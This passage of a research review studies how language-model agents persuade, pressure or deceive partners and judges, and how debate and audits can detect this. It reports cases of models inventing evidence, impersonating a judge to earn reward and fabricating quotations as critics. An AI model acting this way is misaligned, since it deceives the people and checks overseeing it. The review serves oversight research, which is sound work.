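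Their Werewolf players did deceive each other. The werewolves, who must hide among the villagers, won about 72% of games with the trained model, up from 55%. Werewolves that survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. However, the model was rewarded for winning, which werewolves do by misleading the villagers. Comparing survivors with eliminated players also doesn't show how much more the model deceived others after training.

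Search-R1, a model trained to look up information, works without a partner. *SOAR* (2026) describes cases in which it failed to find the evidence it needed, invented some, and still gave the correct answer. Training that rewards correct answers could reinforce this behavior, but these cases don't show that training made it more common.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of human approval, the models misled people far less often. But that reward depended only on the model's own output, so changing someone's mind earned the model no extra reward.

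A reward that depends only on the final result may also be too vague to teach effective tactics. Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents only for winning, with fixed models as the other players. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but fell back to about 0.38 by the end of training. Agents did learn to steer votes when the reward directly measured their influence on voting. Rewards tied closely to an agent's influence on a partner, such as those in MAPoRL and Among Us, may therefore teach both good arguments and manipulation more efficiently.

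Few tests count false claims before and after training for joint correctness. Wei and colleagues counted them, but for training that rewarded only persuasion. Among Us would allow a similar test, since the game determines what each player has seen.

### Whether misleading a partner into a true belief is harmful

Suppose A's invented pricing guide convinces B that the shirt originally cost $100. Arguably, this harms nobody, since B gives up a mistake and a customer who asked only for the price gets the right one. If B is a language model, it is also unclear whether misleading it wrongs anyone. Gorin's example of the doctor and the depressed patient suggests that even manipulating a person toward a good end can sometimes be acceptable.

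But B now also falsely believes that the guide exists, and may cite it to another agent or to the customer. Similarly, an invented safety rating might lead a team to the best product and then appear in the team's explanation of why the product is safe. B also doesn't know why the answer is $100, so it can't adapt the calculation to a 25% discount. The next confident partner may talk it back into $96.

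Lying in support of a correct answer can also do harm in other conversations. Crewmates that had not witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims. Imposters exploited this by copying the way crewmates talked, and they sometimes got an innocent player ejected. Sarkar and colleagues consider the crewmates' untruthfulness potentially dangerous outside the game. Developers who monitor only joint accuracy could easily miss it, because each lie that leads the group to the correct answer raises the score.

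When A is very reliable, pressure can lead B to more correct answers than honest arguments do. In the illustration, if A is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, B ends up right in 77 when A uses pressure and in about 71 when B judges A's honest arguments. That could be used to defend pressure, but A could instead tell B truthfully that it has been right in 95% of such cases. B can weigh that record as a reason, and if B defers every time, it ends up right in 95 of the 100.

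This alternative works only if B can confirm A's record and knows how to use it. Pappu and colleagues found that teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did no better on the moon task after learning which member was the expert. An invented source might well lead such listeners to more correct answers in the short run. But it would work just as well for a partner with a poor record, who would find it harder to mislead a listener that had learned to use track records.

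## Do agents reach the truth more often when they cooperate or when they compete?

A team of agents that must agree on one answer loses an objection as soon as the agent making it gives in. Debate prevents this by having two agents defend opposing answers, without conceding, before a judge who decides which is right. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this format so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

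### Why a lie should lose

The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose an agent supports a wrong answer with a ten-step argument, and one step is false. A judge who has time to check only one step and picks it at random has a 10% chance of finding the mistake. If an opponent points to the false step, the judge can check that one and is certain to find the mistake.

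This fails if the judge can't see that the step is false, a weakness that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) emphasises. It also fails if the opponent can't find the false step in a long and complicated argument, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. In one proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, one agent breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with guarantees for the worst case as well as the average. But when Guan and Hou trained language models in a prover-estimator game in *When Debate Fails*, they found misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

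Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a typical setup, described in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read and can quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't seen. The usual comparison is "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports a similar result from training the debaters. Judges didn't benefit in the same way from more persuasive single advisers.

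Some of this benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence it didn't otherwise have. In another 2024 study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks where the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

Debate can still help people when there is no hidden evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still modest for a choice between two options. With a lone adviser, accuracy was about 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85%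 to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Arguing for what one believes

A debater may have to defend an answer it disagrees with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before they debated. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If models' beliefs are mostly correct, this should give an advantage to debaters defending correct answers.

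In direct comparisons, evaluators rated arguments against a model's own beliefs as higher in quality than arguments for them. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that matched the judge's described views over the one they believed, so letting debaters choose their positions doesn't guarantee sincerity. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more persuasive side was more often right.

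### What training to win teaches

The strongest evidence for competition comes from a training experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was not trained. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The solver earned the share of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic earned the remaining share. Neither reward depended on the answer key.

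Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the higher peak because developers who have no answer key can't tell when a model has started to get worse, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

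The critic didn't become honest, though. Its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward when the judge approved a solution. In trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its step-by-step reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

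They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it. The critic learned this slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge, a weaker model, may have been too unpredictable or too hard to persuade.

Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, compares the two goals more directly. He ran debates about hidden stories with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, leaving the models unchanged and evolving their instructions over 20 generations. In one version, instructions survived if their debater won, while in the other, pairs of instructions survived if the judge chose the right answer. Instructions evolved for winning lost less accuracy on new questions and did at least as well on those questions overall.

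This is weak evidence against cooperation because one member of each "truth" pair still had to defend the wrong answer, so the pair did best when that member argued badly. Also, in one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the contest, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

### Looking for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the agents change sides. Their method borrows from human mediation. It asks two expert agents to find the crux of their disagreement, the premise, inference or smaller question that it turns on. Disagreement Resolution works as follows:

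1. The experts answer separately and explain their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific conflict and decides who has the stronger argument on each one.
3. Each expert keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It then restates its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree or have used five turns.
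5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may reject an answer that both experts support.

One question asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, but the only calculation it gave that reached 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The disagreement depends on whether a solution must use all four numbers. In debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds, even after accepting that Claude's solution was valid. Disagreement Resolution allows an agent in that position to switch answers. The judge reached the right answer with both debate and Disagreement Resolution.

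### When the agents can do without a good judge

Jiang and colleagues argue mathematically that Disagreement Resolution beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence is accurate enough. A debate always ends with two opposing answers. If the judge can't tell which argument is better, it picks the right answer half the time. Under Disagreement Resolution, the experts can settle the question themselves, so the result depends on how often they settle on the right answer.

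The proof measures the accuracy of confidence with the Brier score, β. Let c be the probability that an expert gives to its own final answer, and let Z be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then β is the average of (Z − c)². An expert that picks the likelier of two answers has a c of at least 1/2, so each wrong answer contributes at least 1/4 to the average. It follows that:

- each expert is wrong at most 4β of the time;
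- at least one of the two is wrong at most 8β of the time;
- both are right at least 1 − 8β of the time.

If the judge rejects a shared answer with probability ε, its accuracy is at least (1 − ε)(1 − 8β). Ignoring ε, this is better than a coin toss when β is below 1/16, or 0.0625. For example, an expert that always claims 90% confidence and is right 95% of the time has β = 0.05. Two such experts are guaranteed to lead the judge to the right answer at least 60% of the time. (The paper's own definition compares the expert's belief in the correct answer with its choice, so an expert certain of the wrong answer would get a perfect score. The proof works with the definition given here, which also matches what the experiments measured.)

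None of the four experts in the experiments came close to meeting this condition. Their scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when they ended a turn with the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when they ended with the wrong one. Their average scores, weighted by how often each case occurred, were between 0.24 and 0.27. An expert that always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. At these values 1 − 8β is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

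Jiang and colleagues conclude that the experts were well calibrated when they moved toward the truth and badly calibrated when they moved away from it, but the experts may have been about equally confident in both cases. The researchers counted high confidence as 75% and medium as 50%. GPT-4o would get its published scores if it claimed high confidence about 62% of the time when right and 65% when wrong, and medium confidence otherwise. Its partner could then have learned almost nothing from its stated confidence about whether it was right.

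### Testing the two formats

Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions from three difficult sets: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which the two experts disagreed and one was right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the experts.

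| Source of the final answer | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after independent advice from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. It also won 11 of 12 comparisons when each expert was right on about half the questions, so its advantage didn't come only from one expert dominating.

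Much of the gap came from debate's low score of 49.2%, which is no better than tossing a coin between the experts' two answers. Judges scored 57.0% when each expert argued its case without seeing the other's, which suggests that letting the experts attack each other made the judges less accurate. Independent advice also beat Disagreement Resolution in three of the 12 combinations. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges advised by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57% to 58% with independent advice and 38% to 39% with Disagreement Resolution.

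Trusting the stronger expert would have scored 64.6% overall, more than any other method. A judge might not know which expert is stronger, but developers could find out by testing both on questions with known answers. Only the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did better through Disagreement Resolution than its stronger member did alone.

The judges contributed very little. The experts agreed on about 98% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues describe the judge as a verifier, but with so few rejections it did little verifying. The 62.1% is close to the experts' joint accuracy.

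Debate did better than Disagreement Resolution when judges could follow the arguments better. A test of this used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts and added GPT-4 as a judge. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge on each question set, but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

The experiment also changes two things at once. Disagreement Resolution gives the experts a shared goal and lets them switch answers, while debate does neither. The advantage may come mostly from letting them switch, because an expert that drops its answer after reading the other's reasoning gives useful information that debate discards. Instructions about attitude seemed to matter little, since telling one expert to seek or resist agreement changed the result by at most one question out of 126.

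Jiang and colleagues did not train the experts, and they assume that the experts broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that a dishonest expert could exploit either format. It is therefore unknown whether cooperation would still outperform competition after the kind of training that taught DeepMind's critic to invent quotations.

### Objections that nobody raises

When agents disagree, whether they should cooperate or debate depends on who evaluates the arguments better, the agents or the judge. Cooperating agents reach the right answer when the agent that is wrong yields to the one that is right, while a debate reaches it when the judge picks the right side. Weak judges were right about half the time, so the expert agents only had to settle more than half of their disagreements correctly to do better by cooperating. If their confidence were accurate, the ideal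 rule for yielding would let them do much better than that.

Competition rewards each agent for winning, so an agent can gain as much from a false quotation as from pointing out a real mistake. Cooperation removes that reward, but it also removes the reason to keep objecting. On Humanity's Last Exam, about six in ten discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ended with both supporting the wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right answer each time. In a debate, the judge would still have seen the argument for the right answer.

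Groups of judges can also lose correct answers through discussion. Carro and colleagues let AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. On panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even though the correct minorities were more confident. On more diverse panels, the wrong minorities were more likely to switch. Human judges did best when the researchers combined their decisions in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

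Cooperation also doesn't help when both experts start with the same wrong answer, because Disagreement Resolution never begins. Jiang and colleagues could not observe this weakness because they left out every question on which the experts agreed from the start. A critic rewarded for finding mistakes will look for one even when there is no disagreement. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic examined every solution, but it was the same model as the solver and may have missed some of the same mistakes.

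*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a middle course in which one agent proposes an answer and a critic either agrees or disagrees, so neither has to defend something it thinks is false. The study used five pairings of strong agents and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training the models. In three pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, judges did better with the critic than when they heard only the proposer. The share of wrong answers those judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected almost no additional right answers.

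In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Letting the agents reply to each other made no measurable difference in any pairing, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

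## How can manipulation be told apart from good argument?

Joint accuracy measures how many questions a team gets right, but it doesn't measure how the members came to agree. An agent could raise it by explaining its reasoning more clearly, or by inventing sources to support its correct answers. To tell these apart, developers have to examine which partners the agent persuades and what in its messages persuades them.

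### A worked audit

Suppose developers test an agent in 100 disagreements before training and another 100 afterwards, and it is right in 60 each time. Before training, it persuades 70% of the partners that are wrong and 55% of those that are right. After training, it persuades 85% and 80%. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-to-right switches, out of 60 | 42 | 51 |
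| Right-to-wrong switches, out of 40 | 22 | 32 |
| All switches | 64 | 83 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 20 | 19 |

The agent has become more persuasive but slightly less useful. The gap between how often it persuades a partner when it is right and when it is wrong has fallen from 15 percentage points to 5, so whether a partner gives in now depends much less on whether the agent is right.

Joint accuracy can even rise while this gap shrinks. If the agent were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the same success rates would give a net gain of 56 − 11 = 45 before training and 68 − 16 = 52 afterwards. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, w the share of wrong partners it persuades and r the share of right ones. The net gain per disagreement is then

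qw − (1 − q)r.

With the rates in the table, training raises joint accuracy whenever q is above 62.5%. Developers who looked only at joint accuracy would therefore approve the training for a reliable agent and reject it for a less reliable one, even though it changed both agents' influence in the same way.

An audit of this size could detect the rise in right-to-wrong switches, but the gap could easily have narrowed by chance. A fall from 15 points to 5 would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only if the audit covered roughly 600 disagreements before training and 600 after.

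Partners also change their answers without any persuasion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, when researchers asked agents to reconsider disputed questions alone, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents 12%, and Qwen3-Plus agents 74%. The published counts imply that the GPT-4o agents lost about 24% of their right answers and corrected about 22% of their wrong ones. An audit that doesn't measure how often partners change their answers alone will overcount the changes caused by the agent.

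Joint accuracy also does not measure how much independent support an agreement has. *Who Convinced Whom?* estimates this from ρ, the correlation between three agents' correctness. Their votes count as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent votes, which is 3 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on questions where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, the three votes counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the agents revised their answers alone.

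### Helping and misleading on the same task

The audit compares questions on which the agent is right with different questions on which it is wrong. Partners may give up wrong answers more easily just because they are less sure of them, a problem that also affects the DuET-PD test. A cleaner test has the agent argue for the right answer to a question in one conversation and for a wrong answer to the same question in another. If the agent persuades its partners about equally often in both cases, its success doesn't depend on having the better case.

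Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) set up a test of this kind in *Under the Influence*, using Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One language model plays and another gives advice. In some games the advisor tries to help, and in others it tries to make the player waste moves or reach a dead end. A planning program gives the advisor a correct solution in advance, so weak puzzle skills don't limit its advice.

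The researchers measure three abilities:

- Performance is the share of puzzles a model solves without advice.
- Persuasion is an advisor's success rate in the games where the player, left alone, would not have produced the outcome that the advisor wants.
- Vigilance is a player's score for using advice well. It gains a point for solving a puzzle despite bad advice or because of good advice, and loses a point for failing because of bad advice or despite good advice. The researchers divide the total by the number of games in which advice could have made a difference.

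Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 on ten puzzles. Without advice, GPT-5 solved every puzzle, while Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 28% of its attempts. The researchers conclude that the three abilities are separate. Models that played well did not necessarily detect bad advice, even when warned that the advisor might mislead them. The models wrote more reasoning when the advice was malicious than when it was helpful, even in games where they followed the malicious advice and failed.

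Five models are too few to establish how closely skill and vigilance are related in general. But even one skilled player that follows bad advice shows that skill doesn't guarantee vigilance, so developers can't infer one from the other.

The combined vigilance score can also reward a player for ignoring all advice, although Robinson and colleagues designed it to give no credit for always following or always ignoring advice. A player that solves half the puzzles alone scores 0 with either habit, as intended. But suppose a player solves eight of ten puzzles alone and faces each puzzle once with a helpful advisor and once with a malicious one. If it ignores all advice, it gains eight points for resisting bad advice and loses two for ignoring good advice, which divided by ten gives +0.6. If it follows all advice, it scores −0.6. The researchers also define separate scores for helpful and malicious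 advice, which would reveal both habits.

### Checking what the agent cites

An auditor can split each message into claims and compare them with the information the agent had, as Wei and colleagues did with their prosecutors. If a claim cites a source, the auditor has to check that the source exists and that it supports the claim. An agent might invent a pricing guide, or cite a real one that gives a different price.

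The auditor should check messages that led to correct answers as carefully as the others. Reporting both the number of false claims per message and their share of all claims also helps. If an agent goes from making one false claim in a five-claim message to three in a fifteen-claim message, its error rate stays the same, but its partner receives three times as many false claims per message.

Fact-checking doesn't catch selective evidence, because every fact in the message may be true. To catch it, an auditor has to check whether the agent left out relevant information it had.

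### Removing or replacing the reasons

If a partner changes its answer because of an agent's reasons, it should do so less often when those reasons are removed. In the worked audit, suppose developers cut the reasons and leave only confident assertions. These persuade 45% of partners before training and 75% after, whether the partners are right or wrong. With wrong partners, including the reasons raised the agent's success rate by 25 points before training but only 10 after. Most of the agent's gain from training therefore came from how it asserted answers.

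*Not All Flips Are Conformity* varied the support for a wrong answer. The study told a listener that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it one peer's message in favour of a wrong one. The table shows how often the listener adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
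| An assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| False reasoning about the specific question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

When given no reason, GPT-4o still gave in almost two-thirds of the time. Specific but false reasoning persuaded all three models more often than general text did. A listener can therefore respond to an argument's content without correctly judging whether the argument is sound.

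The rates are probably higher than in ordinary debate, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give in. The more detailed messages were also longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

*Who Convinced Whom?* measured the effects of the final answer and the reasoning in real debate messages separately. With Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's final answer alone multiplied the odds that the listener would choose that answer by about 1.8. The peer's reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7, though the reasoning may still have mentioned the answer before that line.

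In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning from earlier debates, matched each pair in length, and removed every mention of the answer. They then showed the reasoning to Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. On two sets of exam questions, the odds of the correct answer were typically at least seven times as high after correct reasoning as after incorrect reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that how the models use their peers' reasoning depends on whether it is correct.

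Comparing a listener's answers after correct and incorrect reasoning doesn't quite show that it can judge arguments. Suppose correct reasoning triples the odds of the correct answer and incorrect reasoning cuts them to a third. The odds then differ by a factor of nine, even though both kinds of reasoning move the listener equally. The test needs a neutral message as a baseline. If the listener can judge arguments, correct reasoning should move it further toward the truth than incorrect reasoning moves it away.

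Replacing the reasons with other text can also have side effects. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that, in their own test, reasoning about an unrelated problem may still contain useful arithmetic or show the listener a good format for its answer.

### Reasons to trust the speaker

A partner may also have good reason to trust an agent without checking its argument. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested what kind of evidence about a source affects a listener by describing the same peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions.

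The record mattered more than the title in all three models. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the title multiplied them by about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description at all. A listener that treats past accuracy as evidence should behave this way. But the record was only a phrase in the prompt, so an agent could exploit this by lying about its past results.

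The same experiments found that listeners favoured answers labelled as their own, regardless of the evidence. Labelling a peer's text as the listener's own previous answer, without changing the words, raised the odds of that answer by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to another place in the list of answers changed the odds by about 3% at most.

To isolate the effect of one feature of a message, researchers must change only that feature. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that earlier studies often compared a note from the system's operator with a note from a user. The operator's note usually comes before the question and the user's note after the answer options, so the comparison changes both the source and the position. The 2026 study separates the two by moving the same paragraph between positions.

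### Private and public answers

Developers can look for deception by comparing what an agent tells its partner with how it answers the same question in a separate conversation, where it has nobody to persuade. They should ask the question in private several times, because answers vary between tries. They should also ask it after showing the agent its partner's argument, because that argument may have honestly changed the agent's answer.

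In the worked audit, the agent argues for a wrong answer in 40 disagreements. Suppose its private answer was correct in 3 of these before training and in 20 afterwards. Much of its false persuasion would then look like deception, but the switch rates would not show this.

In *Persuade Me if You Can* (March 2025, last revised May 2026), Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues recorded what persuader models thought of the claims they had to defend. Their test measures how models persuade and are persuaded. One model argues for an assigned claim, which is either a matter of opinion or misinformation. The other rates its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5 at the start, after each exchange and at the end.

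Most models were more persuasive when they agreed with the claim they were defending. This makes it harder to tell why an agent is more persuasive when it defends right answers than when it defends wrong ones. It may have better arguments for the right answers, or it may just argue less effectively for answers it disagrees with.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, while o4-mini was both persuasive and hard to persuade. Skill at persuading is therefore a poor predictor of skill as a listener, as in the Sokoban games. A model that resists misinformation may also resist valid corrections, and only a test that offers both, as DuET-PD does, can show whether it does.

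### Whether the partner really changed its mind

The scores in *Persuade Me if You Can* rely on listeners reporting their own agreement, so the researchers checked these reports. A human reader judged whether the listener agreed, disagreed or was neutral in 125 conversations, and this judgment matched the listener's rating 76% of the time. When listeners had to choose among written positions instead of giving a number, their choices matched their ratings more than 90% of the time in most settings. After being given misinformation, models both reported agreement and chose the false answer to a factual question in 64% to 78% of cases.

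The starting ratings were less reliable. When the researchers asked for them five more times, GPT-4o's most common rating matched the recorded one in 66% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B's matched in 16%. When a model's ratings are as inconsistent as Llama's, changes that look like persuasion may be partly random.

Agreement during a conversation can also be misleading. In the misinformation conversations, listeners' agreement dropped when the researchers restated the claim and asked for a final rating. The researchers think some persuaders had drifted toward the listener's view, so the listener was agreeing with something other than the original claim. Coral's measure of persuasiveness also depends on a partner's beliefs during the conversation, so it could count this drift as success.

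A partner may also recognize that advice is bad and still follow it. A later version of *Under the Influence* tested six newer models on web navigation, online shopping and merging computer code. When asked to rate the likely result of an advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave an average of −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice, so they could generally tell the two apart. But they were still vulnerable to malicious advice when they had to act. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, since the models don't seem to assess advice unless asked. An audit that only asked a partner to rate advice would miss this problem.

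### Partners the agent has not met

An agent may learn a tactic that works only on its training partner. *Persuade Me if You Can* pairs each persuader with each listener, so one persuader's results can be compared across listeners. If an agent became much more persuasive with its training partner after training but changed little with other listeners, that would suggest it had learned to exploit that partner.

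Results from *Not All Flips Are Conformity* show the value and limits of this test. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 13.4 percentage points more often when the message included general text that didn't address the problem than when it only asserted the answer. The same kind of text had almost no effect on Qwen3-Plus and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopt the wrong answer 12 points less often. An agent that had learned to pad its messages for GPT-4o would therefore do worse with DeepSeek, and developers would notice. But specific false reasoning persuaded all three models, so an agent that relied on it could succeed with every new partner.

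Testing an agent with new partners is more informative if the partners differ in ability as well as manufacturer. If the agent persuades weak and strong partners equally often when it is right, but mostly weak ones when it is wrong, its arguments for wrong answers probably contain faults that a stronger partner can find. If it persuades strong partners of wrong answers as often as it persuades weak ones, developers need to look more closely at its messages.

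### Bad arguments for true conclusions

An agent can pass the worked audit while manipulating its partners. If it applies pressure only when it is almost certainly right, it might persuade 51 of 60 wrong partners (85%) and only 4 of 40 right ones (10%), for a net gain of 47 correct answers. These results would show that the agent knows when it is right, but not that it gives its partners good reasons.

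Checking facts would expose an invented pricing guide, but a taunt such as "every competent model gets this one" may contain no claim worth checking. Developers can instead ask the partner a related question afterwards. For example, if a shop sells a jacket for $90 after taking 25% off, the original price was $120. A partner that followed the shirt calculation should work this out, but one that gave in to the taunt will probably repeat its old mistake, adding 25% of $90 and answering $112.50. Developers would also have to test the partner on similar questions before the conversation, in case it could already solve them.

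Asking an agent why it changed its answer is less useful, because agents in *Who Convinced Whom?* had often switched before they wrote any reasoning. This was true of 65% of the changes Qwen made after reading a peer's message, 52% of Llama's and 49% of Gemma's. When the agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%.

Intervening inside a model can show that a peer's message caused it to change its answer. When the researchers blocked every attention layer from attending to the message, its influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell by 80% in Qwen, which also carries information through another kind of layer. This shows how the message affected the answer, but not whether the model responded to the message's reasoning or its tone.

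Private answers have a similar weakness because they are also outputs of the model, so training can change them along with the public ones. In the courtroom experiment, for example, training made the prosecutors worse at recognising invented claims. A test that compares public and private answers could therefore classify more of an agent's falsehoods as honest mistakes as training continues.

Knowledge of the subject may not protect human reviewers from being persuaded. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in experiments that participants' expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict greater resistance to persuasion. The researchers suggest that willingness to think carefully about an argument may matter more. Reviewers who judge an agent's messages should therefore work out the answer and check the sources before they read its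 argument.

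## What reduces manipulation and false agreement among cooperating agents?

Audits can detect manipulation but don't stop it. Developers can try to make agents harder to mislead, but an agent that resists every argument also rejects valid corrections. Other remedies change how the agents converse, how the group's answer is used, or what the agents are rewarded for.

### Teaching the listener to recognise tactics

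Huang, Kwak and An found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) that fine-tuning makes some models much harder to mislead but hardly affects others. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for wrong answers to yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and some versions added a claim of authority, statistics or a polite tone. Each model read up to four messages, and the researchers asked the question again separately after each one.

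The researchers trained each of six models on 400 cases in which it had given up a right answer, teaching it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. They then tested it on another 100 such cases. For comparison, they instructed the original model to maintain correct answers when it met persuasive arguments. The table shows how often each version resisted persuasion.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction only | Fine-tuning |
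|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction alone achieved most of what fine-tuning did, and it worked better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a method that adjusts only a small share of the parameters, so the training method may explain some of the differences between models.

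Every message in this test argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini may have learned to recognise tactics, or it may have learned to reject every challenge to its answer. The second possibility is serious because Llama-3.1-8B rejected most valid corrections after Tan and colleagues trained it only to resist persuasion.

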